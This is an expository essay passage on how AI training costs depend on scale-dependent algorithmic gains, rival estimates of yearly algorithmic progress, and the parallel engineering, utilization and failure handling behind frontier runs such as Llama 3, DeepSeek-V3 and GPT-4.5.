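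Large data centers would still be valuable, because their owners could run more copies. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. If each copy needed 10¹⁴ operations per second and the chips ran at 40% utilization, Colossus 1 could run about 1.2 million human-speed copies at once. A newcomer with ten H100s could run about 40.

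## Do better algorithms help without more compute?

Byrnes expects a future algorithm to need very little compute, but the biggest improvements to language models so far seem to save little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. If so, a newcomer with few chips gains less from published ideas than the leading developers do.

### Constant and growing gains

Researchers describe an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. Most of them treat this factor as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations, the new method reaches the same level with

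C ÷ f(C)

This hypothetical example compares two new methods. The steady method cuts the compute needed by a factor of three at every scale. The growing method starts with a factor of 1 (no saving) at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that factor rises tenfold with every 10,000-fold increase in compute. The costs assume 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, as before.

| Compute with the old method | Cost with the old method | Cost with the steady method | Cost with the growing method |
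|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | $1.40 | $0.47 | $1.40 |
| 10²² FLOP | $14,000 | $4,700 | $1,400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | $47 million | $1.4 million |

A student who tried both methods on a tiny model would keep the steady one and reject the other. That choice would waste about $45 million on each frontier training run.

A growing gain appears when two methods have scaling curves with different slopes. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives

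f(C) = constant × C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every size. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with size for as long as both curves hold.

### A halving every eight months

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress assumes that the gain at any given date is the same for small and large runs. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well each predicted text from Wikipedia and other standard collections. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which the calendar year makes every parameter and every token count for more:

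effective N = N × e^(pt)
effective D = D × e^(qt)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the rates of progress. In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 20,000 in ten years. Gundlach and colleagues put the total for 2012 to 2023 at 22,000. Ho and colleagues still concluded that growing compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had.

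Their formula lets a new method shift the scaling curve sideways without changing its slope. They knew this might be wrong, so among some 90 versions of the formula they tried three with other assumptions about the exponents, including exponents that change over time. These versions predicted unseen results almost as well as the preferred one. They therefore could not tell from the data whether progress came from a steady stream of new ideas or from a few old ideas that help more as models grow. Newer models were usually larger, so the two explanations predict similar scores.

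Parker Whitfill raised a different problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). Developers may choose how much data to use based on how good their methods are, which would distort the estimated benefit of extra data. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this benefit, so underestimating the benefit makes the rate too high. By his first rough estimate, the rate could be about nine times too high. If that correction applied to the whole result, the halving time would be about six years instead of eight months.

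### What small experiments can account for

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring its parts separately. They began with ablations, which replace one component of a network at a time with an older equivalent. Starting from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they measured how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain on its own |
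|---|---|
| Rescaling the vectors before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a version of the Adam update rule, instead of simpler gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) in the feed-forward block | 1.17× |
| A simpler rescaling formula (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Choice among three common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

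None of these saves a factor of two, and their combined saving is smaller than the product of their separate savings. The group built a "retro" Transformer with the older activation function, rescaling, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Multiplying the separate gains implies that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured factor was 1.33. The full change from an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that preceded the Transformer, to a modern Transformer should give a 21.7× gain by the same multiplication, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components from the same period work better together. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

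The combined figures come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs give 2.7× instead of 1.33×, and 5.9× instead of 7.9×, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain, but they are small by either method. After adding generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×), the group reached a total of about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

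### Two changes that grow with scale

The group then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, to compare how fast their loss fell as compute increased. The avoidable loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for the modern Transformers. By the formula above, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C.

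The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter target of 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77, not far from the 60 that Ho and colleagues attributed to the switch from LSTM to Transformer.

The retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's. The group also found little difference in slope between AdamW and the simpler update rule. In these experiments, then, the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer changed the slope and the later refinements hardly did. (Hardly is not the same as not at all. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it would add a factor of about 1.6 over five orders of magnitude.)

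The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan's group at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models and little for more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. Later work traced the earlier advice to small experiments, a parameter count that left out the vocabulary tables, and the way Kaplan's group raised the learning rate at the start of each run.

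Gundlach and colleagues took the original Chinchilla formula as correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice. At 1.3×10²² FLOP, the rules lead to very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion |

Both models take the same compute to train, but the smaller one reaches a lower loss. A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule could match the larger model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. The saving is only about 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the group's formula gives about 18× at 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice, so the 3.7× is only a potential saving.

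### Rebuilding the total

To compare their results with the 22,000× figure, Gundlach and colleagues evaluated every gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP, their compute level for 2023. Because the gains multiply, each one's share of the total has to be calculated from their logarithms, which add.

| Change | Gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to an early Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
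| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and later refinements | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5. The group attributes this gap to better data, better tokenizers, innovations they didn't include, or errors in the slopes.

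The same improvements give only about a 20× gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues note that Moore's law, the historical doubling of chip performance every two years, would by itself give 32× in a decade. By their account, people who trained very small models gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

However, the larger figure also applies to runs that smaller companies can afford. A run of 1.3×10²² FLOP costs about $18,000 at the prices used here, and GPT-4 is thought to have taken some 1,500 times as much compute. If the extrapolation is right, matching that $18,000 run with 2012 methods would cost about $61 million.

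### Fast against one baseline, absent against another

When an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with exponentially growing compute and never changes the design. The developer's efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because each larger run extends the Transformer's lead. The advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2×, so progress measured against that baseline is zero.

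Both measurements are correct. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much worse off the developer would be with the technology of 2012, while the comparison with last year's methods shows whether last year's research made this year's model cheaper. A forecast that extends the 63% into the future therefore assumes that compute will keep growing, even though it appears to be about better algorithms.

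Byrnes used similar reasoning to argue that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact of the method used to estimate it. One reader objected that the data of Ho and colleagues include many models of different sizes from the same years, so the fit should be able to detect improvement that depends only on time. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should find no progress. The reader conceded that compute and time rise together so closely in the data that the result is very noisy. This correlation is also why the three versions with other exponents fitted about as well as the preferred one.

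### How far to trust the reconstruction

The extrapolation is the weakest step. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments took roughly 2×10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, about 28 cents of H100 time, but the 352× figure applies to runs some 65,000 times as large. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called the step heroic, though he was discussing an earlier version of the paper that extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP. He pointed out that scale dependence might itself depend on the scale at which one measures it.

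Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their total depends on the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by changing that gap by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, a spread of nearly two orders of magnitude. When they also let the predicted losses at that compute level change, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, but that test is harsher than necessary because it contradicts their own measurements.

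The total has also changed as the group revised the work. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave 6,930×, about twice the current figure. The share from scale-dependent changes stayed close to 90%, so the claim that a few gains that grow with scale dominate is more robust than any particular total.

Better tuning of the LSTMs could weaken that claim as well. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but the group found very little research on scaling LSTMs. It tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network and tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than those with one, but it could not search every setting. As a caution, it notes that people long believed simple gradient descent was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap. On the other hand, every model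 in the experiments read passages of only 128 tokens, so a Transformer could benefit little from its ability to use distant text.

Other critics object that Gundlach and colleagues tested too few innovations. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, one reader counted more than 40 published innovations, compared with the six they tested. They did not test latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the keys and values, or Muon, an optimizer that the reader credited with a gain of about 2×. They also did not test reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

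A co-author replied that these are important but outside the study's scope. The study tries to explain an estimate for 2012 to 2023, and most of them came into use later. This is a fair defence of the reconstruction, but the result therefore can't show that recent progress depends on scale to the same degree.

Some of the omissions could strengthen the case for scale dependence. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, cites two papers in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute. The gain is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one paper and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the reconstructed total to nearly 12,000×. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works badly on models below a certain size, because a model has to succeed sometimes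 before training can reward its successes, but it found no conclusive measurements.

Ho, who led the study that the paper questions, agrees that a handful of scale-dependent changes probably produced much of the progress he and his colleagues measured, and that almost all existing estimates were therefore misleading. But he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper, and he thinks better data also explains a large part of the progress. He points out that models improved in the year before his essay even though training compute hardly grew, which scale dependence alone can't explain.

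### How much do methods improve in a year?

The disagreement about scale is one reason estimates of the yearly rate differ so much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a roughly 2- to 6-fold improvement per year, which matches the range that Ho and colleagues found. Later estimates include some well below that range and some well above it.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives estimates at the high end. It combines many tests into a single scale of ability to compare models that never took the same test. Its main method gives an improvement of 6× a year, with intervals that run from 2× to 50× across model families. Two other methods give 20× and 10×, the latter with a range that reaches 400×. The data include some models with extensive post-training, so the result covers more than the 2024 study did.

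Ho's own guess is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×. The guess covers better data and post-training as well as algorithms. He admits that the number sounds odd, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs don't look very different. A more direct comparison implies a lower rate, 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a broad knowledge test.

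Experiments that hold more things fixed show much slower progress. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) studies the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Every entrant uses the same data, and the record-setting programs are public. Gundlach estimates that training efficiency rose 1.61-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 30-fold in total. His paper with Fogelson and colleagues implies almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP from 2012 to 2023.

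The agreement is partly luck. From 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the paper implies a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun figures imply 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that the contestants found tricks that work only at one model size or only in this contest. He also suspects that his paper missed some real innovations. Almost none of the speedrun's gains seem to depend on scale, but the contest rules exclude the kind of change in model size that would reveal such a dependence.

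*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports a much larger gain over the same seven years, a 700-fold fall in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss. Gundlach's estimate rises to about 300-fold if he also counts better data and better use of it, so the two figures may differ largely because of what each includes.

Patel and Han varied the recipe and the data separately in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models with the public recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. With the data held fixed, six years of better recipes cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, or 1.24× a year. Patel and Han expect this to understate the benefit for larger models, because several newer components exist to keep large runs stable.

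These findings bear on a dispute between Byrnes and Dario Amodei over how fast algorithms improve. In 2025 Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was then about 4× a year. Byrnes objects in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this rate would compound to a factor of 16,000 over the seven or more years Amodei has worked on Transformers. Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule, come to perhaps 10×. He lists longer texts, better data and more efficient use of chips separately, and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice.

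Some readers defended Amodei by saying that his rate describes the present, and that progress may have been slower when fewer people worked on the problem. Others took his figure to include better training data. Byrnes replied that even a generous reading implies an improvement of at least 3,000× in seven years, which he still finds unbelievable, and that Amodei's wording doesn't seem to include data. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, whereas Amodei can see unpublished results, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

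| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pretraining progress is mostly data* | recipes only, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× |
| Gundlach | fixed data and model size | 1.6× | not given |
| Gundlach and colleagues | reconstruction with growing compute | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | pretraining, with growing compute | 2.7× | 1.8–5.3× |
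| Amodei, 2025 | unclear | 4× | not given |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | test scores, some post-training | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho's guess in his essay for Epoch AI | all training, including data | 10× | 2–50× |

(The reconstruction's range comes from the gentler of its two sensitivity tests, spread over 11 years.) The rates are generally higher when a source allows more to vary. They are lowest where the data and the size of the run stay fixed, higher where compute grows, and highest where better data and post-training also count. Much of the apparent conflict between rates of 1.24× and 10× therefore comes from different definitions of algorithmic progress.

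### Splitting the credit

When the gains from better algorithms grow with scale, there is no single answer to how much of a model's ability comes from the algorithm and how much from compute. The table uses the group's figures of 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP and 3,360× at 1.3×10²² FLOP to give each model's effective compute, relative to a small run with the methods of 2012.

| | Run of 10¹⁶ FLOP | Run of 1.3×10²² FLOP |
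|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 1 | 1.3 million |
| Methods of 2023 | 20 | 4.4 billion |

Going from the old methods and a small run (top left) to the new methods and a large run (bottom right) multiplies effective compute by 4.4 billion. If the methods improve before the run grows, they contribute a factor of 20, or 13% of the gain on a log scale. If the run grows first, they contribute a factor of 3,360, or 37%. The ratio between these two factors, 168, is a gain that appears only when the new methods and the large run are combined, so it can be credited to either.

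Economists and game theorists sometimes average over the possible orders, a method called the Shapley value. Here it would assign algorithms 25% of the credit, but that number reflects a convention about fairness, not a fact about the models. The same difficulty affects Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their regression attributes the gains from larger runs to compute, although those runs would have produced weaker models with older methods.

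Some improvements can't be meaningfully described by an efficiency gain. Patel and Han argue that work on model design was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, since bigger runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. A method that keeps a large run from failing may save no compute in a small run that would have succeeded anyway. At the size where the old method fails completely, f(C) has no finite value.

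These findings give some support to the view that the algorithm is the cheap part. One public idea, the Transformer, seems to account for most of the measured gain, and later refinements bring modest gains at any fixed size. Byrnes takes this as evidence for Christiano's suggestion that people quickly get close to the best that their hardware and data allow. But an idea that costs little to obtain can still reduce the compute needed by a factor of hundreds.

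Better algorithms can widen the gap between large and small developers, which supports the view that scale is the barrier to competition. Suppose two developers, one with ten times the compute of the other, both replace their LSTMs with Transformers. Both get better models, but the one with more compute gains more. If the fitted exponents hold, matching the larger developer's new model with an LSTM would take about 24 times as much compute as matching the smaller developer's, up from ten times before the switch.

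Scale dependence also affects the cost of finding out what works. Gundlach and colleagues note that some methods might do harm in small runs and help only in large ones, so a developer who tests ideas only in small runs could reject the best of them. Forethought adds that such ideas become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would stand out today, because it might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one. The first developer to reach a new scale may have to pay for expensive tests, while a later one with the same compute could find the same method with much less skill.

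Forethought concludes that a legal limit on the size of training runs would slow progress more than people expect if they assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year. That conclusion depends on how researchers would respond. They have had good reason to look for methods that suit ever larger runs, because compute kept growing. Under a fixed limit, they would look for other kinds of improvement. The speedrun contestants work under such a limit, and their progress has recently accelerated.

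## How much of the difficulty is parallel engineering?

The speedrun contestants train on eight chips in a single server, so they avoid most of the engineering a frontier run requires. Meta had to coordinate up to 16,384 chips to train one model. In a cluster that size, chips can easily spend most of their time waiting for data, for one another or for repairs.

### Why a large model needs many chips

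During training, the chips have to store much more than the parameters. With the Adam update rule and the usual mix of number formats, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes:

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Parameter in 16-bit format, for most calculations | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 |
| More precise 32-bit copy of the parameter | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

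For the largest Llama 3 model, this comes to

405×10⁹ × 16 bytes ≈ 6.5 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the training state alone would fill 81 chips. (Meta added up its gradients in 32-bit format, which brings the total closer to 7.3 terabytes.) The chips must also hold each layer's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them.

Finishing training in a reasonable time requires far more chips than fitting the model in memory does. Meta's published total of 30.84 million chip-hours would take about 43 years on the 81 chips needed for memory, but 78 days on 16,384 chips.

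The chips can't work separately and combine their results at the end, because every update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. Meta's batch sizes imply that the run consisted of about 1.1 million successive updates. At the full batch size and Meta's reported speed, each took a little over six seconds. In that time, all 16,384 chips had to do their part of the calculation, exchange results and arrive at the same new parameters.

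### Ways to divide the work

Data parallelism is the simplest method. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model and computes gradients for its share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and make the same update, so the copies stay identical. They exchange a gradient for every parameter once per update. For most of its training, Llama 3 ran on 128 groups of 128 chips, and each chip handled about 3.2 billion parameters. The gradients for those parameters take up 12.7 gigabytes in 32-bit format. Meta's network could carry 50 gigabytes per second to each chip, so the transfer takes about a quarter of a second, and part of it can happen while the chips are calculating.

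Data parallelism alone wastes memory because every group stores the same training state. Sharding gives each group only a slice of that state. Before the chips run a layer, they collect its parameters from one another, and after the backward pass each chip receives only the summed gradients for its own slice. Without sharding, each chip training Llama 3 would have held about 51 gigabytes of training state. Sharding also adds traffic between chips. To limit it, Meta kept the collected parameters in memory after the forward pass, so the chips didn't have to collect them again for the backward pass.

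Tensor parallelism splits the tables of numbers inside a layer. Eight chips each multiply the same token vectors by their part of a table, and they must combine their results before the next block can start. They do this after every attention and feed-forward block, in both the forward and backward passes. For one text of 8,192 tokens, the vectors amount to 268 megabytes each time. A Llama 3 chip would take part in about 512 such exchanges per update, totaling at least 137 gigabytes. Over the links between servers, that would take nearly three of the six seconds, and the chips could do little else while they waited. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism within a server, where much faster links called NVLink connect eight chips.

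DeepSeek had slower links. It trained on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA altered to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the H800's NVLink bandwidth is 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek considered tensor parallelism too inefficient at that speed and trained without it.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so in every layer the chips have to send each token's vector to the chosen experts and then collect the results. This traffic is heavy and uneven, because some experts may be chosen more often than others.

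### Idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. The largest Llama 3 had 16 stages of about eight layers each, and each stage passed its results to the next. The stages exchange fairly little data, but the later ones are idle until the first text reaches them.

Developers reduce the waiting by cutting each batch into micro-batches. Suppose each of p stages takes one unit of time per micro-batch. The last stage has to wait p − 1 units before it can start, so m micro-batches take m + p − 1 units in total, and each stage works for only m of them. The idle share is

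(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 16 stages, chips are idle 94% of the time if there is one micro-batch, 19% if there are 64, and 5.5% if there are 256.

However, the size of the batch limits the number of micro-batches. Llama 3's full batch contained 2,048 texts, or 16 for each of the 128 groups. By the formula, 16 stages with 16 micro-batches would be idle 48% of the time. Meta reduced this by interleaving: each chip got several short pieces from different parts of the model instead of one long block of layers, so the first text reached the last chip sooner. With v pieces per chip, the idle share falls to

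(p − 1) / (v × m + p − 1)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't give v, but the layout it describes suggests eight pieces of one layer each, so the table uses v = 8. The other assumptions are one text per micro-batch and a constant batch of 2,048 texts. The last two rows are hypothetical.

| Chips | Texts per group | Idle share, simple pipeline | Idle share, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 32 | 32% | 5.5% |
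| 16,384 | 16 | 48% | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 8 | 65% | 19% |
| 131,072 | 2 | 88% | 48% |

The first two rows fit Meta's measurements well. Meta's utilization was 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384, a drop it attributes to the smaller batch per group. The extra idle time in the table would reduce 43% to 40.7%.

If a developer used 131,072 chips, eight times as many as Meta, the chips would be idle almost half the time even with interleaving. A larger batch would keep them busy, but beyond some size, adding more text improves each update very little. The developer would have to change the layout, and probably the training recipe as well.

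Meta's utilization was lowest, at 38%, when it trained on texts of about 131,000 tokens. For those it also used context parallelism, which splits a single text among groups of chips. Tokens near the end of a text attend to more earlier tokens, so Meta evened out the work by giving each group one piece from each half of the text.

Engineers have to find a combination of these methods that fits in memory and wastes little time. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports tests of many combinations for a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 of NVIDIA's A100 chips. Utilization ranged from 47% to 62%, and the slowest layout took a third longer per update than the fastest. Several other layouts ran out of memory. The choice is harder on 16,384 chips, and Meta built software to predict a layout's speed and memory use before trying it.

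### How DeepSeek hid its communication

DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, needed even more communication than Llama 3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, with 16 pipeline stages and experts spread over 64 chips in eight servers. Exchanging data took about as long as calculating, so if the chips had done one after the other, they would have been calculating only about half the time.

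DeepSeek's engineers developed a schedule called DualPipe, which feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. A chip can then pair the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another, exchanging data for one while it calculates for the other, but the chips have to store two copies of the parameters. The engineers also wrote their own communication software and set by hand how many of each chip's processing units should move data instead of calculating.

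DualPipe also reduces idle time at the start and end of each batch. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, one of which is spent computing parameter gradients. With 16 stages, the formulas in DeepSeek's report give 45 units of idle time per batch for a standard schedule and at most 14 for DualPipe.

DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in an 8-bit number format, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16 bits. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. If one scale covers a whole table, a single very large entry can leave too little precision for the small ones. DeepSeek therefore gave each small block of numbers its own scale. Its engineers then found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it added up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one test. They solved this by moving the running totals to a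 more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trial runs with two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

Perfect overlap and 8-bit arithmetic could each halve the chip-hours at most, so together they could cut them by at most a factor of four. The real saving was surely smaller, because attention and several other parts stayed in more precise formats, and an ordinary schedule would also have hidden some of the communication. Even so, the two together may have saved about as much as mixture of experts and the later Transformer refinements, to which Gundlach and colleagues attribute a combined factor of 2.6.

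### Failures

A training run on thousands of chips also has to survive constant breakdowns. During a 54-day period of Llama 3's training, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, which is about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of these, problems with the chips' main memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches and cables 35. (Meta attributes 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions to the chips and their memory, but its own counts add up to 64%.)

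The individual parts were fairly reliable. If Meta used all 16,384 chips throughout, each chip, together with its share of the servers and network, caused an unexpected interruption about once every six years. But one failure can stop the whole job. Training then has to restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and repeat the work done since.

Meta kept useful training time above 90% by automating most of its handling of interruptions. Only three interruptions in the 54 days needed significant manual work. Its engineers built tools to find faulty parts quickly, and shortened restarts and checkpoints. They also had to look for chips that still worked but had become slow, since a single slow chip can hold up thousands of others. Midday heat also changed the training speed by 1–2%.

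The problem gets worse as clusters grow. OpenAI's network engineers explain in a podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), that doubling a system's size halves the time between failures if the failures are independent. At the failure rate per chip that Meta saw, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted every half hour. If each interruption loses ten minutes of work, Meta's cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the larger one a third.

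OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) is the most detailed public account of how a developer handles this at the 2026 frontier. OpenAI spent two years developing a new network protocol with Microsoft, NVIDIA and three other chip companies. In a conventional network, each transfer follows a single path, and a failed link on that path would often crash the training job or stall it for many seconds while the network found a new route. The new protocol spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using a path within microseconds if data goes missing. OpenAI also split each chip's network connection among eight separate networks, so a chip that loses one link still has seven-eighths of its bandwidth. The design can connect about 131,000 chips with two layers of switches instead of three or four.

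OpenAI says that several network links sometimes failed every minute during training without measurably affecting the run. It also says that, while training a recent frontier model, it restarted four switches without telling the people in charge of the run. The company doesn't report its utilization, so outsiders can't tell how much chip time the new network saved.

### The price of low utilization

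Chip time costs the same whether or not a chip is doing useful work. If utilization falls from 40% to 20%, a $100 million run needs twice the chip-hours and costs $200 million. It also takes twice as long on the same cluster. The extra $100 million would pay for nearly 290 early-career researchers for a year at $350,000 each.

Small improvements are valuable too. Raising utilization from 40% to 41% would save about $2.4 million on this run, enough to employ seven such researchers for a year. On a $50,000 university run, the same improvement would save $1,200, which would hardly justify a week of work. The value of good parallel engineering grows in proportion to the size of the run, so a small developer has little reason to acquire the skill until its runs get larger.

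### Why has utilization barely changed?

With so much money at stake, one might expect utilization to rise steadily, but it hasn't. A reader of Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collected these figures:

| Model or training system | Year | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPUs | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
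| MegaScale | 2024 | about 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | about 32,000 H100s | 39% |

The reader says the AI model Claude wrote most of the comment, with many corrections, so there is reason for some caution about the list. The Llama 3.1 figures match Meta's, and *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling such systems, gives 46.2% for the run on 6,144 TPUs. The other three have less support.

One could conclude that engineering adds little. The highest figure is less than twice the lowest, and the reader argued from this that system optimizations had contributed a factor of about 2, far less than the "up to 20×" in the first version of Byrnes's essay. Utilization also can't exceed 100%, so engineering can't keep making training ten times cheaper every few years.

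But the same reader suggested that most of this work offsets the growing communication burden of larger clusters. Byrnes adopted this idea in his revised version and compared it to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. If a company's utilization is the same as last year but it trains on more and faster chips, its engineers may have done a lot of work that isn't reflected in the utilization figure. Another reader added that engineers have to redo part of the optimization for every new kind of chip.

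The table supports this second interpretation. A V100 has a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second, so 30% utilization is roughly 38 trillion. Meta got 400 trillion from each H100 while 16,384 of them worked together. Its engineers thus had to supply each chip with data about ten times as fast, and coordinate thousands of chips, to keep utilization near 40%. The pipeline calculation shows that a simple pipeline would have left Llama 3's chips idle nearly half the time, compared with about a tenth with interleaving, and that this difference alone would have raised the cost by more than 70%.

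Utilization is also an incomplete measure of engineering. It leaves out time lost to failures. A developer that switches to 8-bit arithmetic may train much faster without raising its utilization, if it compares its speed with the chip's higher 8-bit peak. The usual measure also excludes repeated work. Chips that are short of memory often discard intermediate results and calculate them again, which most likely explains why utilization on the 6,144 TPUs was 57.8% when every operation was counted but only 46.2% by the usual measure. Meta saved enough memory to avoid this recalculation when it trained on texts of 8,192 tokens.

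Byrnes's estimate of the total benefit depends on the starting point. He thinks optimization could make training perhaps 20 times as efficient as a careless first attempt on the same hardware. Starting many months later, after engineers have made the easy improvements, he expects perhaps another factor of three. A reader who commented on the first version doubted that the total reaches ten. Both estimates suggest that a newcomer who did this work badly could pay several times as much as Meta for the same model.

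### What GPT-4.5 required

OpenAI staff described the human effort behind one such run in a recorded discussion in 2025. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary with quotations, reports that the project began about two years before the model's release, when OpenAI knew a large new cluster was coming. The project took hundreds of people and almost all the company's effort. Researchers and systems engineers started designing the model together six to nine months before the run.

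The software that had trained GPT-4 was no longer adequate for GPT-4.5. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several. OpenAI also had to change how it stored and managed the run's state.

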